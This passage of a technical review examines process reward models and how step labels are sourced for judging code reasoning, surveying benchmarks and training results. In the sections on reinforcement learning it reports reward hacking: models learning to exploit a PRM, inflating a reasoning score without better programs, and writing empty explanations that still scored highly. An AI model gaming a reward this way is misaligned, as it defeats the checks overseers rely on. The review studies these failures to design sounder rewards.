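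GPT-5 gave a valid witness for only 41.4% of its correct verdicts of this kind. The rate was 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 25% and 31% for the other models. GPT-5 made no formatting errors, so the witnesses the tool rejected were rejected for their content.

The other 59% do not necessarily rest on wrong reasoning, because the graph format is awkward and the researchers used a single checking tool where the competition that supplied the programs uses several. On 40 short programs, Claude gave a valid witness 80% of the time, about twice its rate on the full set. When asked instead for a logical condition on the inputs, such as "x is negative and y is zero", it matched the true condition exactly in 87% of attempts. This fell to 77% when the conditions included squares and products. Some of the misses described only some of the inputs that make the program loop forever, so they scored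 zero even though Claude had identified a real cause.

The study has no such check for the opposite verdict, that a program always ends. Under the competition's scoring, that verdict earns two points if it is correct, even with no evidence attached, and about two thirds of the programs do always end. A reviewer who reads "this access is safe" likewise has no such check for the claim.

A model is also more likely to get a yes-or-no question right by luck than to guess an exact output string. Suppose that 60% of a model's chains are faultless and that the rest reach the right verdict half the time. The model is then right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its right answers rest on a faulty chain. When the question is whether some code is safe, the share of right answers with wrong steps is therefore probably higher than the share measured on output prediction, at least for a model that is equally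 good at both tasks. Wrong equations could also lead to sound ranges in the interval tests of the last section, even though the answers there are not yes or no.

### Where the steps go wrong

Tang and colleagues examined 50 wrong output predictions by Qwen2.5-7B and found that 47 came from errors in simulating the code's execution and three from misunderstanding the code. In one case, the model correctly described a loop that continues while a string contains an "a", then said that "biec" contains an "a" and entered the loop. A mistake this small is easy to miss in a long explanation that otherwise describes the program correctly.

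Training a model on code execution removes some of these errors but not others. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, studied a model trained partly on records of Python runs, in which each executed line is followed by the state of the variables. The model predicted 85.0% of CRUXEval outputs correctly. Strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong predictions.

Rahmani then tested chains of nested function calls. On non-string data such as numbers and lists, the model got all 70 chains of five calls right. For strings, he kept only functions that the model handled well one at a time, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. If errors were independent, the model would get about 79% of five-call chains right, but it got only 25%. He attributes this to the way language models split text into chunks, since the same characters can fall into different chunks when their neighbours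 change. A step judge that is accurate on isolated string operations could therefore be badly overconfident about a chain of them.

Long runs fail in another way. In a test with up to 128 reassignments of five variables, the model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64, mostly because it wrote down a wrong next command. When Rahmani supplied the true command at each step, the model still had 90% accuracy after 128. In the failed runs, then, it was mostly updating the variables correctly but following commands that weren't in the program. An interpreter that compares each state with the true run would mark nearly everything after the first wrong command as an error, even though each state follows from the line before it. Anyone reading those labels could wrongly conclude that the model can't update variables, when its main failure was in writing down the next command.

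### Program state in real repositories

All of these programs are small. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi et al., 2026) introduces SWE-FLUX, a benchmark built from 12 real Python projects with 70,000 to 760,000 lines of code. Its 480 questions are about what happens when particular tests run, and the answers come from recorded runs. The median question involves 603 function calls and almost 4,000 executed lines. Models could search and read the project but not run it, which is roughly a reviewer's situation when the code won't build.

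GPT-5.4, the best of five models, answered 37.7% of the questions correctly. The table shows its results on four kinds of question.

| What the question asks about | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Properties that hold across all the tests | 81% |
| Paths within one function, one test | 70% |
| Values and state, one test | 48% |
| Which assignment supplies each later use, one test | 7% |

The benchmark scores only answers, so it can't show directly how many right answers rest on wrong steps. But each of these questions could be a single step in an argument about a bug, and an argument that needs several such steps will often include a wrong one. Formatting explains few of the errors. Taherkhani and colleagues inspected all 299 of GPT-5.4's wrong answers and attributed 93% to real misunderstandings of how the program ran. Models sometimes followed the right path through a loop but reported a value from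 an earlier pass, and in an explanation, the correct path makes the wrong value look well supported. In Rahmani's long runs, by contrast, the updates were correct but the path was wrong.

The 81% needs careful interpretation because those properties only have to hold in the runs that the tests trigger, a much weaker requirement than for an invariant. Some of the questions also have yes-or-no answers. In one case from the plotting library matplotlib, GPT-5.4's answer was that a sensible-looking property held, but it didn't hold in the recorded runs.

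Taherkhani's team also took 58 questions that GPT-5.4 had answered correctly and changed the inputs in the tests. Its score fell from 100% to 43%. That exaggerates the effect, since the procedure searched for inputs that would make GPT-5.4 fail. Two other models, which were not used in the search, dropped from 48% and 47% to 24% on the same questions. If the code runs, a labeller can easily test a right answer by changing the input and checking whether the model still answers correctly.

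## Where do step labels come from, and what does each kind measure?

An interpreter can label any step that predicts a variable's value in one run. Other steps need another source of labels, and the source determines what "right" means. A "right" label can mean that a person checked the step, that a model continuing from the step reached the known answer, that a program containing the step passed its tests, that several readings by a model agreed, or that a formal tool accepted the step. A process reward model learns to predict whichever of these its training labels record.

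### Labels from people

PRM800K, the dataset behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*, is the best-known set of human step labels. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions and kept about 800,000 of them, after removing quality-control questions and steps that labellers couldn't complete. Labellers saw the correct final answer to each problem but no worked solution. To join the main phase, they had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. (That was the bar for admission, and it doesn't show how often two admitted labellers agreed with each other.)

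To get more out of each label, the team mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM, which meant the PRM had misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, where a large PRM replaced the human labellers, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as picking solutions at random. But it requires knowing the correct answers, so a team labelling arguments that some code is safe can't pick out the convincing wrong ones unless it already knows which code is safe.

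The instructions to labellers matter even more for code. Labellers marked a step as negative unless it was correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and free of computations that are hard to verify, so a true step with a difficult calculation got the same label as a false one. Under the similar rubric in *VersaPRM*, a step is bad if checking it takes extensive effort. In school and contest mathematics, these rules reward models for showing their work. In an argument about a program, however, the step the proof depends on is often hard to check, such as "the index stays below the length through all six nested loops". The labels therefore measure how easily a reader can check a step as well as whether it is true. Ease of checking may be worth rewarding, but training on these labels does not train a PRM to score a true invariant with a long proof above a false one.

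In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find the first wrong step in model-written solutions. The experts didn't have to solve the problems, but they hesitated when unsure of the right approach, so the team gave them reference solutions. Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more, one at a time, until three gave the same answer, and discarded the solution if three never agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions and left 3,400. The middle columns of the table show how often the first three experts agreed on the remaining solutions.

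| Source of problems | Agreement, solutions with an error | Agreement, solutions without one | Right answers that contain a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH (contest problems) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (mostly olympiad level) | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Across the whole set, the first three experts agreed on about 66% of solutions, or roughly 46% if the discarded solutions are counted. Some of the disagreement must come from the task itself, since there is only one way to report "no error" but many places to put the first error. But even with specialist knowledge and a worked solution to consult, the first three experts agreed less than half the time on incorrect solutions to the hardest problems. The last column shows that the gap between outcome and step labels also appears in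 mathematics and widens quickly as the problems get harder.

Labeling steps to a stricter standard takes longer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains expert labels for every step of 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. A step counted as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, or if it used a result without stating and applying it properly. The 1,860 labels took over 500 hours, including three rounds of review, which is about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, labeling a dataset the size of PRM800K would take 215,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work for one person.

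One of their examples closely resembles a claim about all inputs. Gemini stated that an equality held in general but had shown it only at a single point. The human labellers rejected the step, while an open-weight model acting as verifier accepted it without mentioning the leap. Verifiers that look good on easier labels can do badly on these. On the task of finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* and 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*, where GPT-5 scored 69.7. (The score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and flawless solutions.)

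Human step labels also exist outside mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers logic and the sciences. Its three annotators per solution agreed unanimously on between 72% and 92% of samples, depending on the subject, and the team discarded about 15% of the data. But none of these datasets contains arguments about what a program can do. The closest work on code appears to be *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains a PRM on reasoning about which tests would expose a bug. To evaluate the PRM, the team inspected 450 step labels by hand and corrected 46 of them, or 10.2%. People who see a label before they judge the step may be inclined to leave it alone, so independent labelling might have turned up more disagreement. A test that exposes a bug is also something that one run can confirm. (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's experts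 read reasoning about code too, but they judged whole chains.)

Such a dataset for claims about all inputs would need an equivalent of the reference solutions that *ProcessBench* gave its labellers. For a claim that an index never goes outside its array, the equivalent is a proof, or a range that an analyser has already established. Without one, the labellers would have to work out the proof themselves, which might take longer than the 16 minutes per step.

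### Labels from sampled continuations

Rollout labels avoid human labour by asking what happens next. Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A second model, the completer, takes the task and the steps so far and writes N different continuations, each ending in an answer aⱼ. With a* as the known answer, there are two ways to label the step:

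soft label = (number of continuations with aⱼ = a*) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one aⱼ = a*, otherwise 0

*Math-Shepherd* used 8 continuations per step from a 7-billion-parameter completer, on about 440,000 solutions to school and contest problems. If the solutions averaged five steps, that would be nearly 18 million continuations. For convenience, *Math-Shepherd* trained its PRM on the hard labels, which marked a step as correct if at least one of its 8 continuations succeeded. The paper accurately describes the two labels as "has potential" and "no potential".

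Given 256 solutions by a 67-billion-parameter model to each of 500 contest problems, the PRM trained on these labels picked a correct one 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% for an outcome model and 45.4% for a majority vote. Reinforcement learning with the PRM raised a smaller model's score on the same kind of problem from 28.6% to 33.0%, while an outcome reward raised it to 31.3%. Both experiments measured final answers, which the labels are also based on. As Pandit and colleagues point out, such a PRM measures whether a step could lead to the right answer, not whether the step is right.

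In mathematics the two often coincide, because it is hard to reach an answer like 3,417 by accident. They come apart when the answer is a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose a model has just written a wrong step in an argument about whether an array access is safe. Suppose also that 10% of continuations notice the mistake, repair it and reach the right verdict, and that half of the other 90% land on the right verdict anyway. The chance that a continuation succeeds is then

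0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

All 8 continuations fail with probability 0.45⁸, or about 0.2%, so the wrong step gets the label "correct" 99.8% of the time. If the question had an open-ended answer that a flawed continuation could never guess, only the 10% would succeed, and the figure would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The inputs are invented and the calculation treats the continuations as independent, so this is only an illustration.

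A stricter rule helps, though less for verdicts than for open-ended answers. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* counts the first step of a chain as correct only if at least half of its continuations succeed, and judges most later steps relative to the success rate before them. The example below applies the one-success rule and the half rule to the same wrong step with 8 continuations.

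| Rule for "correct" | Yes-or-no verdict | Answer that cannot be guessed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 99.8% | 57% |
| At least half succeed | 74% | 0.5% |

Soft labels keep more information, but they are noisy when N is small. Suppose continuations reach the correct verdict 80% of the time from a right step and 55% of the time from a wrong one. With 8 continuations each, the wrong step gets a soft label at least as high as the right one about 20% of the time. More continuations would make this error less frequent, but under the one-success rule they also make wrong steps more likely to pass. The wrong step with the open-ended answer passes 57% of the time with 8 continuations and 88% of the time with 20.

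A correct step can also get a 0 if the problem is hard for the completer. If only 5% of continuations from the step succeed, all 8 fail about 66% of the time. A true invariant whose proof is too hard for the completer would get the same label as a false one. The same step can therefore get different labels depending on which model writes the continuations.

Continuations from the same wrong step all build on the same mistake, so they tend to reach the same answer, which the 50% in the example doesn't show. The step's score therefore depends on whether that answer happens to be right. In the `store` example, the false claim that the loop writes past the end of the array leads nearly every continuation to "yes, it can", which is correct, so the step would get full marks however many continuations the team sampled. In the string search from Sistla and colleagues, the misuse of `i < len` leads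 continuations towards "safe", which is wrong, so the step would probably score low.

Labeling steps with rollouts also requires knowing the correct verdict on the code. If the code is safe, establishing that takes a proof that covers every input, and the proof could supply better step labels than sampling would.

### Labels from running code

When a model is writing a program rather than reasoning about an existing one, tests can replace the known answer. In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) treat each line as a step. To label the first t lines, they have the model complete the program 20 times from that point and run every completion against the task's unit tests. If any completion passes all of them, the lines count as correct. This is a rollout label with the one-success rule, but a program is much less likely to pass several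 tests by chance than a model is to guess a correct "yes".

Testing every line this way would be slow, so the team uses binary search to find where the program goes wrong. In a five-line program, the search first tests lines 1 to 3, and some completion passes, so the fault must come later. It then tests lines 1 to 4, and no completion passes, so lines 1 to 3 get the label +1 and lines 4 and 5 get −1. A 30-line program needs at most 5 such checks, or 100 completions, while checking every line would take up to 600.

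Binary search relies on the fact that if the first five lines can lead to a working program, so can the first four. But 20 samples may miss a working completion that exists. If only 5% of completions from a good midpoint succeed, all 20 fail 36% of the time, and every line from that midpoint on gets the label "incorrect". Lines can also be wrongly labeled "correct". The label measures whether the program is still recoverable, so a line that sets a total to the wrong number counts as correct if a later line can reset it.

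Dai and colleagues trained on about 30,000 coding problems and report higher pass rates on HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench for both models they tried. They got the best results by using the PRM both as an additional reward for each line and as the starting point for the value model, which forecasts future reward during training. They present the PRM as a way to guide the model when a program fails and the tests alone give it nothing to learn from, not as a check on reasoning. In their view, checking intermediate steps matters less for code than for mathematics, because incorrect code is unlikely to pass all of a problem's tests. When a program passes, they reduce the weight of the PRM's reward to a tenth.

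*Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from working programs instead and treats each line as a positive example. To get negative examples, a second model rewrites a line, sometimes changing what it does (a mutation) and sometimes keeping its meaning (a refactoring). The new line is labeled positive if the altered program passes the tests and negative if it fails. This produced 3,469 positive and 2,674 negative training examples. Unlike a rollout, this procedure doesn't need to sample continuations, because the rest of the program is already there.

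This method needs good tests. Ye and colleagues noticed that some lines containing errors still passed all three tests that come with each MBPP problem, so they had language models write more tests. In the `store` function, for example, a correct version limits `n` to 15, and a mutation might change the limit to 16. Every test with a string shorter than 16 characters still passes, so the faulty line gets a positive label. Even a test with 16 characters might pass, since the stray write may go unnoticed.

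The preprint reports a pass rate 10.5% above the starting model. It reports the gain over outcome-supervised reinforcement learning as 5.1% in one place and 4.4% in another. This small gap is weak evidence for the labels themselves, because the MBPP test set had only 100 problems and the process and outcome models learned from different data, which the team acknowledges makes the models hard to compare. The published version reports that the advantage is mainly in complex tasks. It also reports good results with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs.

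Neither procedure carries over to arguments about all inputs. In both, the step is a piece of code, and running the finished program shows whether it passes the tests. A sentence such as "after the `if`, `n` is at most 16" is not part of a finished program that could be tested this way. One could imitate the mutation method by changing the number in the sentence. "At most 15" is false, and a run with `n` equal to 16 shows it. "At most 17" is true but looser, and no run can establish that it is true, so again only the negative labels could be trusted.

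Imitating the search for the first failing line works no better. A model can complete an argument 20 times from any point, but only the final yes-or-no verdicts can be compared. A wrong step would pass almost every time, because at least one of the 20 continuations would very likely reach the right verdict by luck. Tests made such lucky successes rare for code, but no such tests exist for a claim about all inputs.

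### Labels from other models

A language model can also label steps by reading them. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. They then kept one check that agreed with the vote on every step and used it as a training example. The procedure uses no human labels or known answers, so in principle it would work on any argument about code. But it takes a lot of computation, with about a million checks for 64,000 solutions.

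A PRM trained on the voted labels scored 67.5 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 63.9 for training on single checks and 66.4 for training on checks by a model that knew the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that knowing the answer helped less than voting because the answer anchors the verifier, which then approves faulty steps in solutions that end correctly and rejects sound steps in those that don't. The same could easily happen with code. A verifier told that `store` is unsafe would have a reason to approve the false claim about its loop.

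The team also labelled 788 steps themselves without looking at the model's labels. The vote matched their labels on 89% of steps, and a single check matched on 76%. If the 16 checks made mistakes independently at that rate, the vote would be right almost 99% of the time. Part of the difference may be human error, but most of it probably comes from steps that the model repeatedly gets wrong, because voting removes random mistakes but not shared ones. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that feedback becomes more exposed to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

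Voting helped less in *Hard2Verify*. Pandit and colleagues had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20B check steps with little reasoning, and majority votes over up to 16 checks barely improved on a single check. Letting the same model reason for longer raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9. They suggest that many rushed judgements can't replace more thought about each step. This result is compatible with the more favourable one if verifiers make mostly random errors on easier problems and mostly shared errors on hard proofs. Mistakes about code can also be shared, since the agent that called the string search safe did so in several runs, for much the same reason each time.

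Rahman and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with rewards from a PRM that explains its judgements. The model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when rewards were based on known answers. The PRM's reward was its overall verdict on each solution, so the result doesn't show that rewarding individual steps helps. Training with a PRM that judged steps without explanations gave an average of only 44.1%, although that PRM had scored higher on *ProcessBench* (67.5 against 65.7).

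When a good solution already exists, a model can label steps by comparing them with it. In *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2026), a model matches each step to the relevant steps of a reference solution, explains the match and labels the step, all in one pass. This used fewer than half as many tokens as labelling by tree search, a more elaborate kind of rollout. The improvement over outcome models was often small. On MATH, for example, a PRM combined with voting reached 24.1% and an outcome model with voting 23.8%. The method assumes a sound reference, which for an argument about all inputs would be a proof of the property. The label then measures whether the model could map the step onto that proof. This seems most useful when a team has a few hundred proved functions and wants labels for thousands of differently worded arguments about them.

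### Labels from formal tools

Formal tools can supply labels that don't depend on opinion or chance, as long as the steps are written in a language the tools can read. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) presents FoVer, a method that does this with two tools. Z3, a solver that determines whether logical formulas can all be true at once, labels the steps of first-order logic problems. Isabelle, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, labels the steps of formal proofs. People have mostly used such tools to check whole solutions, but FoVer applies them to each step. The resulting dataset is FOVER-40K.

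A positive label here means that the step is valid under the rules of the formal system, regardless of how easy the final answer is to guess or how skilled the completer is. For the step "if `n` is at most 15 and `i` is less than `n`, then `i` is at most 14", this is what a labeller would want to know, because the label covers every value of `n` and `i`.

Most reasoning about code, however, is in prose. FoVer trains a PRM on formal steps in the hope that its judgement will carry over to informal ones. Rahman and Alsharari (2026) report in *VeriBound* that PRMs trained this way also got better at judging steps in mathematics, natural-language inference and general reasoning, but none of the benchmarks they list for this transfer tests arguments about programs.

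*VeriBound* itself tries to explain the transfer with a theorem. In simplified notation, it bounds the error on new tasks like this:

test error ≤ training error + Δ + D + 2DL + C(m)

Here Δ is the share of labels that the formal tool gets wrong, which should be tiny. L measures how sharply the PRM's score can change between similar steps. C(m) collects the remaining terms, which depend on the model's flexibility and the number m of labelled steps. It shrinks as m grows. D is the total variation distance between the distributions of training steps and test steps, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of steps. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap.

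For this purpose D is likely to be close to 1, because the set of all steps written in Isabelle's syntax contains nearly every step in the Isabelle half of the training data and practically no English sentences about C programs. The Z3 half has its own formal notation, so adding it changes little. Since the errors in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, a bound above 1 rules nothing out. More training data wouldn't help, because D doesn't depend on m. The theorem is informative only when the new tasks already look a lot like the old ones, but FoVer is surprising because it seems to work when they don't.

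The argument also requires the tool's label to change gradually as a step changes, which is a problem for code. A 0-or-1 label meets this requirement only if right and wrong steps always stay a certain distance apart, but `i < 16` and `i <= 16` differ by one character, which can decide whether an access is safe. The distance D compares steps without their labels, so the argument also relies on an unstated assumption that the same step would get the same label on both kinds of task.

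The numbers Rahman and Alsharari report don't fit the theorem. D is one of the terms on the right-hand side, so the bound can never be lower than D, but one table lists a bound of 0.252 for a D of 0.30. They also give an accuracy of 78.6% in one table and an "empirical error" of about 0.08 in others, with no clear link between the two. Their paper is therefore poor evidence that training on formal steps will transfer to prose about code, and the evidence for transfer has to come from FoVer's own experiments.

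It would be more direct to collect formal labels on programs. The interval tests by Mitchell and colleagues already contain the necessary parts. Storing the verification tool's verdicts on the models' ranges would give step labels that cover all inputs, though only for ranges in small programs, and cases that the tool can't decide would need a third label. SecCodePRM, which the next section describes, applies the idea to security, using labels from the static analyser CodeQL.

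## What have process rewards achieved on code and vulnerability analysis?

Most published results on process rewards for code are about writing new programs, where tests can check the finished code. The tests show whether a process reward led to more working programs, but not whether it led to sounder reasoning. Vulnerability analysis often has no such test, and the few results depend on known bugs and the patches that fixed them.

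### Selecting programs with a PRM trained on mathematics

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, tested whether a PRM's training in mathematics carries over to code. They trained two PRMs from the same 72-billion-parameter base model. They trained the mathematics PRM on PRM800K and the *Math-Shepherd* data, filtered to keep only steps where several language models agreed on the location of the error. For the code PRM, they used reasoning and programs that a language model wrote for coding problems, and a language model also provided the labels.

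Each PRM then picked one of eight candidate programs (or of four when QwQ generated them), and the benchmark's tests checked whether that program worked. The table shows the published results averaged over HumanEval+, MBPP+, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench.

| Model writing the programs | Single attempt | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
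| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The mathematics PRM did better than the code PRM in eight of their twelve direct comparisons, worse in two, and tied in two. The largest relative gain was on LiveCodeBench, where the mathematics PRM raised the smallest model's score from 14.2% to 22.6%. On BigCodeBench with QwQ, neither PRM did better than a single attempt.

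So a PRM can help pick working programs without being trained on labelled code. It is less clear whether this ability comes from learning to judge mathematical steps. The two PRMs differed in subject and in how their labels were sourced and filtered, so better labels may explain why the mathematics PRM performed better. Both PRMs also started from a model ten times the size of the smallest model used to write programs. A model that large may recognise good code before any PRM training, and the comparison doesn't test one of the same size without that training.

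Chen and colleagues used a measure based on the model's gradients to look for patterns shared by mathematics and code answers. The answers that the PRM picked in the two subjects resembled each other more than unselected answers did (30.95 against 26.75). In one of their examples, the PRM gave higher scores to responses that included reconsideration. Reconsideration may well go with good work in both subjects, but it can also appear in a wrong argument. The code experiments measured only whether the selected program worked, so they don't show whether either PRM could find a wrong step in reasoning about code.

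Two other systems, *DreamPRM-Code* (2025) and *FunPRM* (2026), treat each function as a step. They prompt the model to divide its program into functions, and the PRM scores each one in turn. Rollout labels for half-finished programs are noisy, so both systems correct them during training with the more reliable test results for finished programs. A function is a more natural unit than a line because it has a purpose of its own, but it is too large for reasoning about existing code. The `store` example is a single function, and the question is whether the loop or the line after it writes out of bounds.

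### Rewarding reasoning only when the program works

PRMs have a worse record as rewards for reinforcement learning. In its January 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek listed them among its unsuccessful attempts for three reasons: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, correct labels for them are hard to get at scale, and a model in training learns to exploit the PRM. DeepSeek found that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers, but that their advantage in large-scale reinforcement learning was too small to justify the extra computation.

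That was one team's experience, not a controlled comparison, but it was influential because R1 did so well with simple answer checks. Later teams have found a way to limit the third problem when tests are available.

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards reasoning only if the program that follows it works. Its reward model gives all the reasoning before a program a single score between 0 and 1, so it isn't strictly a PRM.

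To get training data, the team had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B write reasoning for coding problems and then rewrite it. Some rewrites were meant to improve the reasoning, and others to introduce a flaw such as a factual error or a missing link. The reward model learned from pairs in which one version should score higher. For a pair with scores s₁ (better) and s₂ (worse), the loss is

loss = −log σ(s₁ − s₂)

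where σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If the better version scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. These labels record what the rewriting model was told to do, so a failed attempt to add a flaw still counts as a worse version.

For the reinforcement learning, Fan's team used a variant of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several responses to each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each response earned

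R = R_format + R_outcome + [R_outcome = 1] · R_reasoning

R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout, and R_outcome is 1 if the program passes every test. The bracket is 1 when the program passes and 0 otherwise, so the reasoning score counts only for passing programs. A well-formatted response whose program fails earns 1 regardless of its reasoning. Two well-formatted responses that pass, with reasoning scores of 0.3 and 0.8, earn 2.3 and 2.8. The reasoning score is especially useful when every program in a group passes, because the outcome rewards are then identical and the model would learn nothing from them alone.

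| Benchmark | Before training | Outcome reward only | ReCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 56.1% | 58.5% | 68.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 3.8% | 15.1% | 20.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 6.9% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| BigCodeBench, hard | 18.2% | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Average over all benchmarks | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.5% |

These results are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The LiveCodeBench percentages are consistent with sets of 41 easy and 53 medium problems. If those were the sizes, ReCode's gain over the outcome reward was only four easy problems and three medium ones. However, ReCode was also ahead on every other benchmark. With the same reward model, Qwen3-4B reached 36.1% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 32.5% with the outcome reward alone.

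Requiring a response to pass every test before adding the reasoning score seems to matter a lot. When the team added the score to every response, the score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while the programs stopped improving. Weighting the score by the share of tests passed worked better, but not as well as requiring a full pass.

### Flawed reasoning behind working programs

A sound plan can lead to a program that fails because of a missing import, and a flawed plan can lead to one that passes by luck. Fan and colleagues call this the reasoning-implementation gap and describe it as small, but their appendix suggests that it is large, at least for flawed plans that pass. There, they used GPT-4o-mini to judge the reasoning behind 33,146 programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, all of which followed their stated plan.

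| Reasoning judged | Programs that passed | Programs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 3,133 | 8,376 |
| Flawed | 5,051 | 16,586 |

By this count, 62% of the working programs came from flawed reasoning. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 91 of 100 sampled cases. If it was wrong on 9% of all the programs, and every error was to mark sound reasoning as flawed in a working program, about 25% of the working programs would still have flawed reasoning.

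The table also shows that the judged quality of reasoning was only weakly related to success. Programs passed 27% of the time after reasoning judged flawless and 23% of the time after reasoning judged flawed. With so many programs, this small difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Either many of the flaws were harmless, or the judge missed what made programs fail.

Fan's team built a benchmark to test reward models on reasoning itself. It has 219 pairs drawn from LiveCodeBench problems, each with one sound and one flawed line of reasoning about the same problem. GPT-4o selected candidates and discarded those whose code didn't follow the plan, then two of the researchers checked the rest by hand. Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

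ReCode's reward model preferred the sound reasoning in 62.6% of 219 pairs, where guessing would get 50%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 63.7% and DeepSeek-V3 66.9%, but the differences between the three models are well within the margin of error for so few pairs. On the code portion of RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the better of two finished solutions, the ReCode model scored 88.6%. It is much better at recognising good programs than good reasoning, though its training examples were all reasoning. It didn't need to judge reasoning reliably to succeed in reinforcement learning, because the tests had already removed the programs that don't work.

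### A PRM for reasoning about bugs

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* comes closer to reasoning about existing code, and its PRM scores separate steps. The model receives a problem description and a faulty program. It analyses the bug, designs an input to trigger it and predicts the correct output. The test succeeds if the faulty program gives the wrong output for that input and the model's prediction is right, and a reference solution can confirm both.

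The team further filtered the PRM's rollout labels by having DeepSeek-V3.2 judge each step as well. They kept a chain only if the two labels matched on every step, which left 23,100 of 55,200 chains (42%).

The PRM's accuracy was 77.1% on 450 steps with human-checked labels, compared with 57.1% for labeling every step correct. The published precision and recall are enough to reconstruct the full counts.

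| Human-checked label | PRM accepted | PRM rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 202 | 55 |
| Wrong | 48 | 145 |

The PRM thus accepted 25% of the wrong steps, which is clearly better than chance and was good enough to be useful for search. When the PRM guided a 7-billion-parameter model by keeping the best partial chains at each step, the model produced successful tests for 15.1% of tasks, compared with 11.0% for a single unguided attempt. Some of the difference may come from trying more candidates.

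We can't tell from the 77.1% whether the PRM is safe to use as a reward, because the 450 steps come from ordinary attempts at the task, and a model in training can start to produce different kinds of steps. The team tried the same PRM under several conditions, again with a 7-billion-parameter model. The last column converts the published percentages into numbers of tasks out of 437.

| When the PRM's score counted | Successful tests | Tasks |
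|---|---|---|
| Never (outcome reward only) | 25.2% | 110 |
| Always | 23.3% | 102 |
| If the input triggered the bug or the output was right | 24.0% | 105 |
| Only if both were true | 27.7% | 121 |

When the PRM's score always counted toward the reward, the model learned to write empty explanations. In one example, the whole bug analysis is "Logical flaw." and the remaining sections are blank. The PRM had learned to judge real attempts and could give a high score to a response that wasn't one. No test set of real attempts, however large, would reveal this weakness.

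Differences of eight or eleven tasks could partly be luck. The benefit of the strictest condition is more convincing because it appeared on all three benchmarks and for both model sizes the team tested.

The study also compares ways of turning step scores into rewards. Giving each step its own reward worked best, at 27.7%. Giving the whole chain a single reward yielded 26.8% with the minimum step score, 25.9% with the product, 24.7% with the average and 23.8% with the last score. Zhang and colleagues had found the last score best for PRMs with rollout labels. The two results don't conflict directly, because Zhang and colleagues were selecting finished answers in mathematics, while the labels in this study measured progress relative to the previous step and had passed a second judge.

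Using the PRM's scores only when an attempt passes its test keeps the model from exploiting the PRM, but it gives up much of the original reason for step labels, which was to locate the mistake in a failed attempt.

The test-generation team also uses a second method for cases where the model finds an input that triggers the bug but predicts the wrong output. The model then learns from a copy of itself that has seen the correct output. This method alone brought the success rate to 28.4%, higher than with the PRM alone. Adding the PRM raised it to 28.8%, which is two more tasks out of 437. Adding the PRM helped the 3-billion-parameter model more, raising its rate from 23.1% to 24.7%.

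### When every attempt fails

Outcome rewards also give GRPO nothing to learn from when every sampled attempt at a problem is wrong, because all the attempts get the same reward. A process reward could in principle distinguish a nearly correct attempt from a badly wrong one, but Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) proposed a different remedy in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*.

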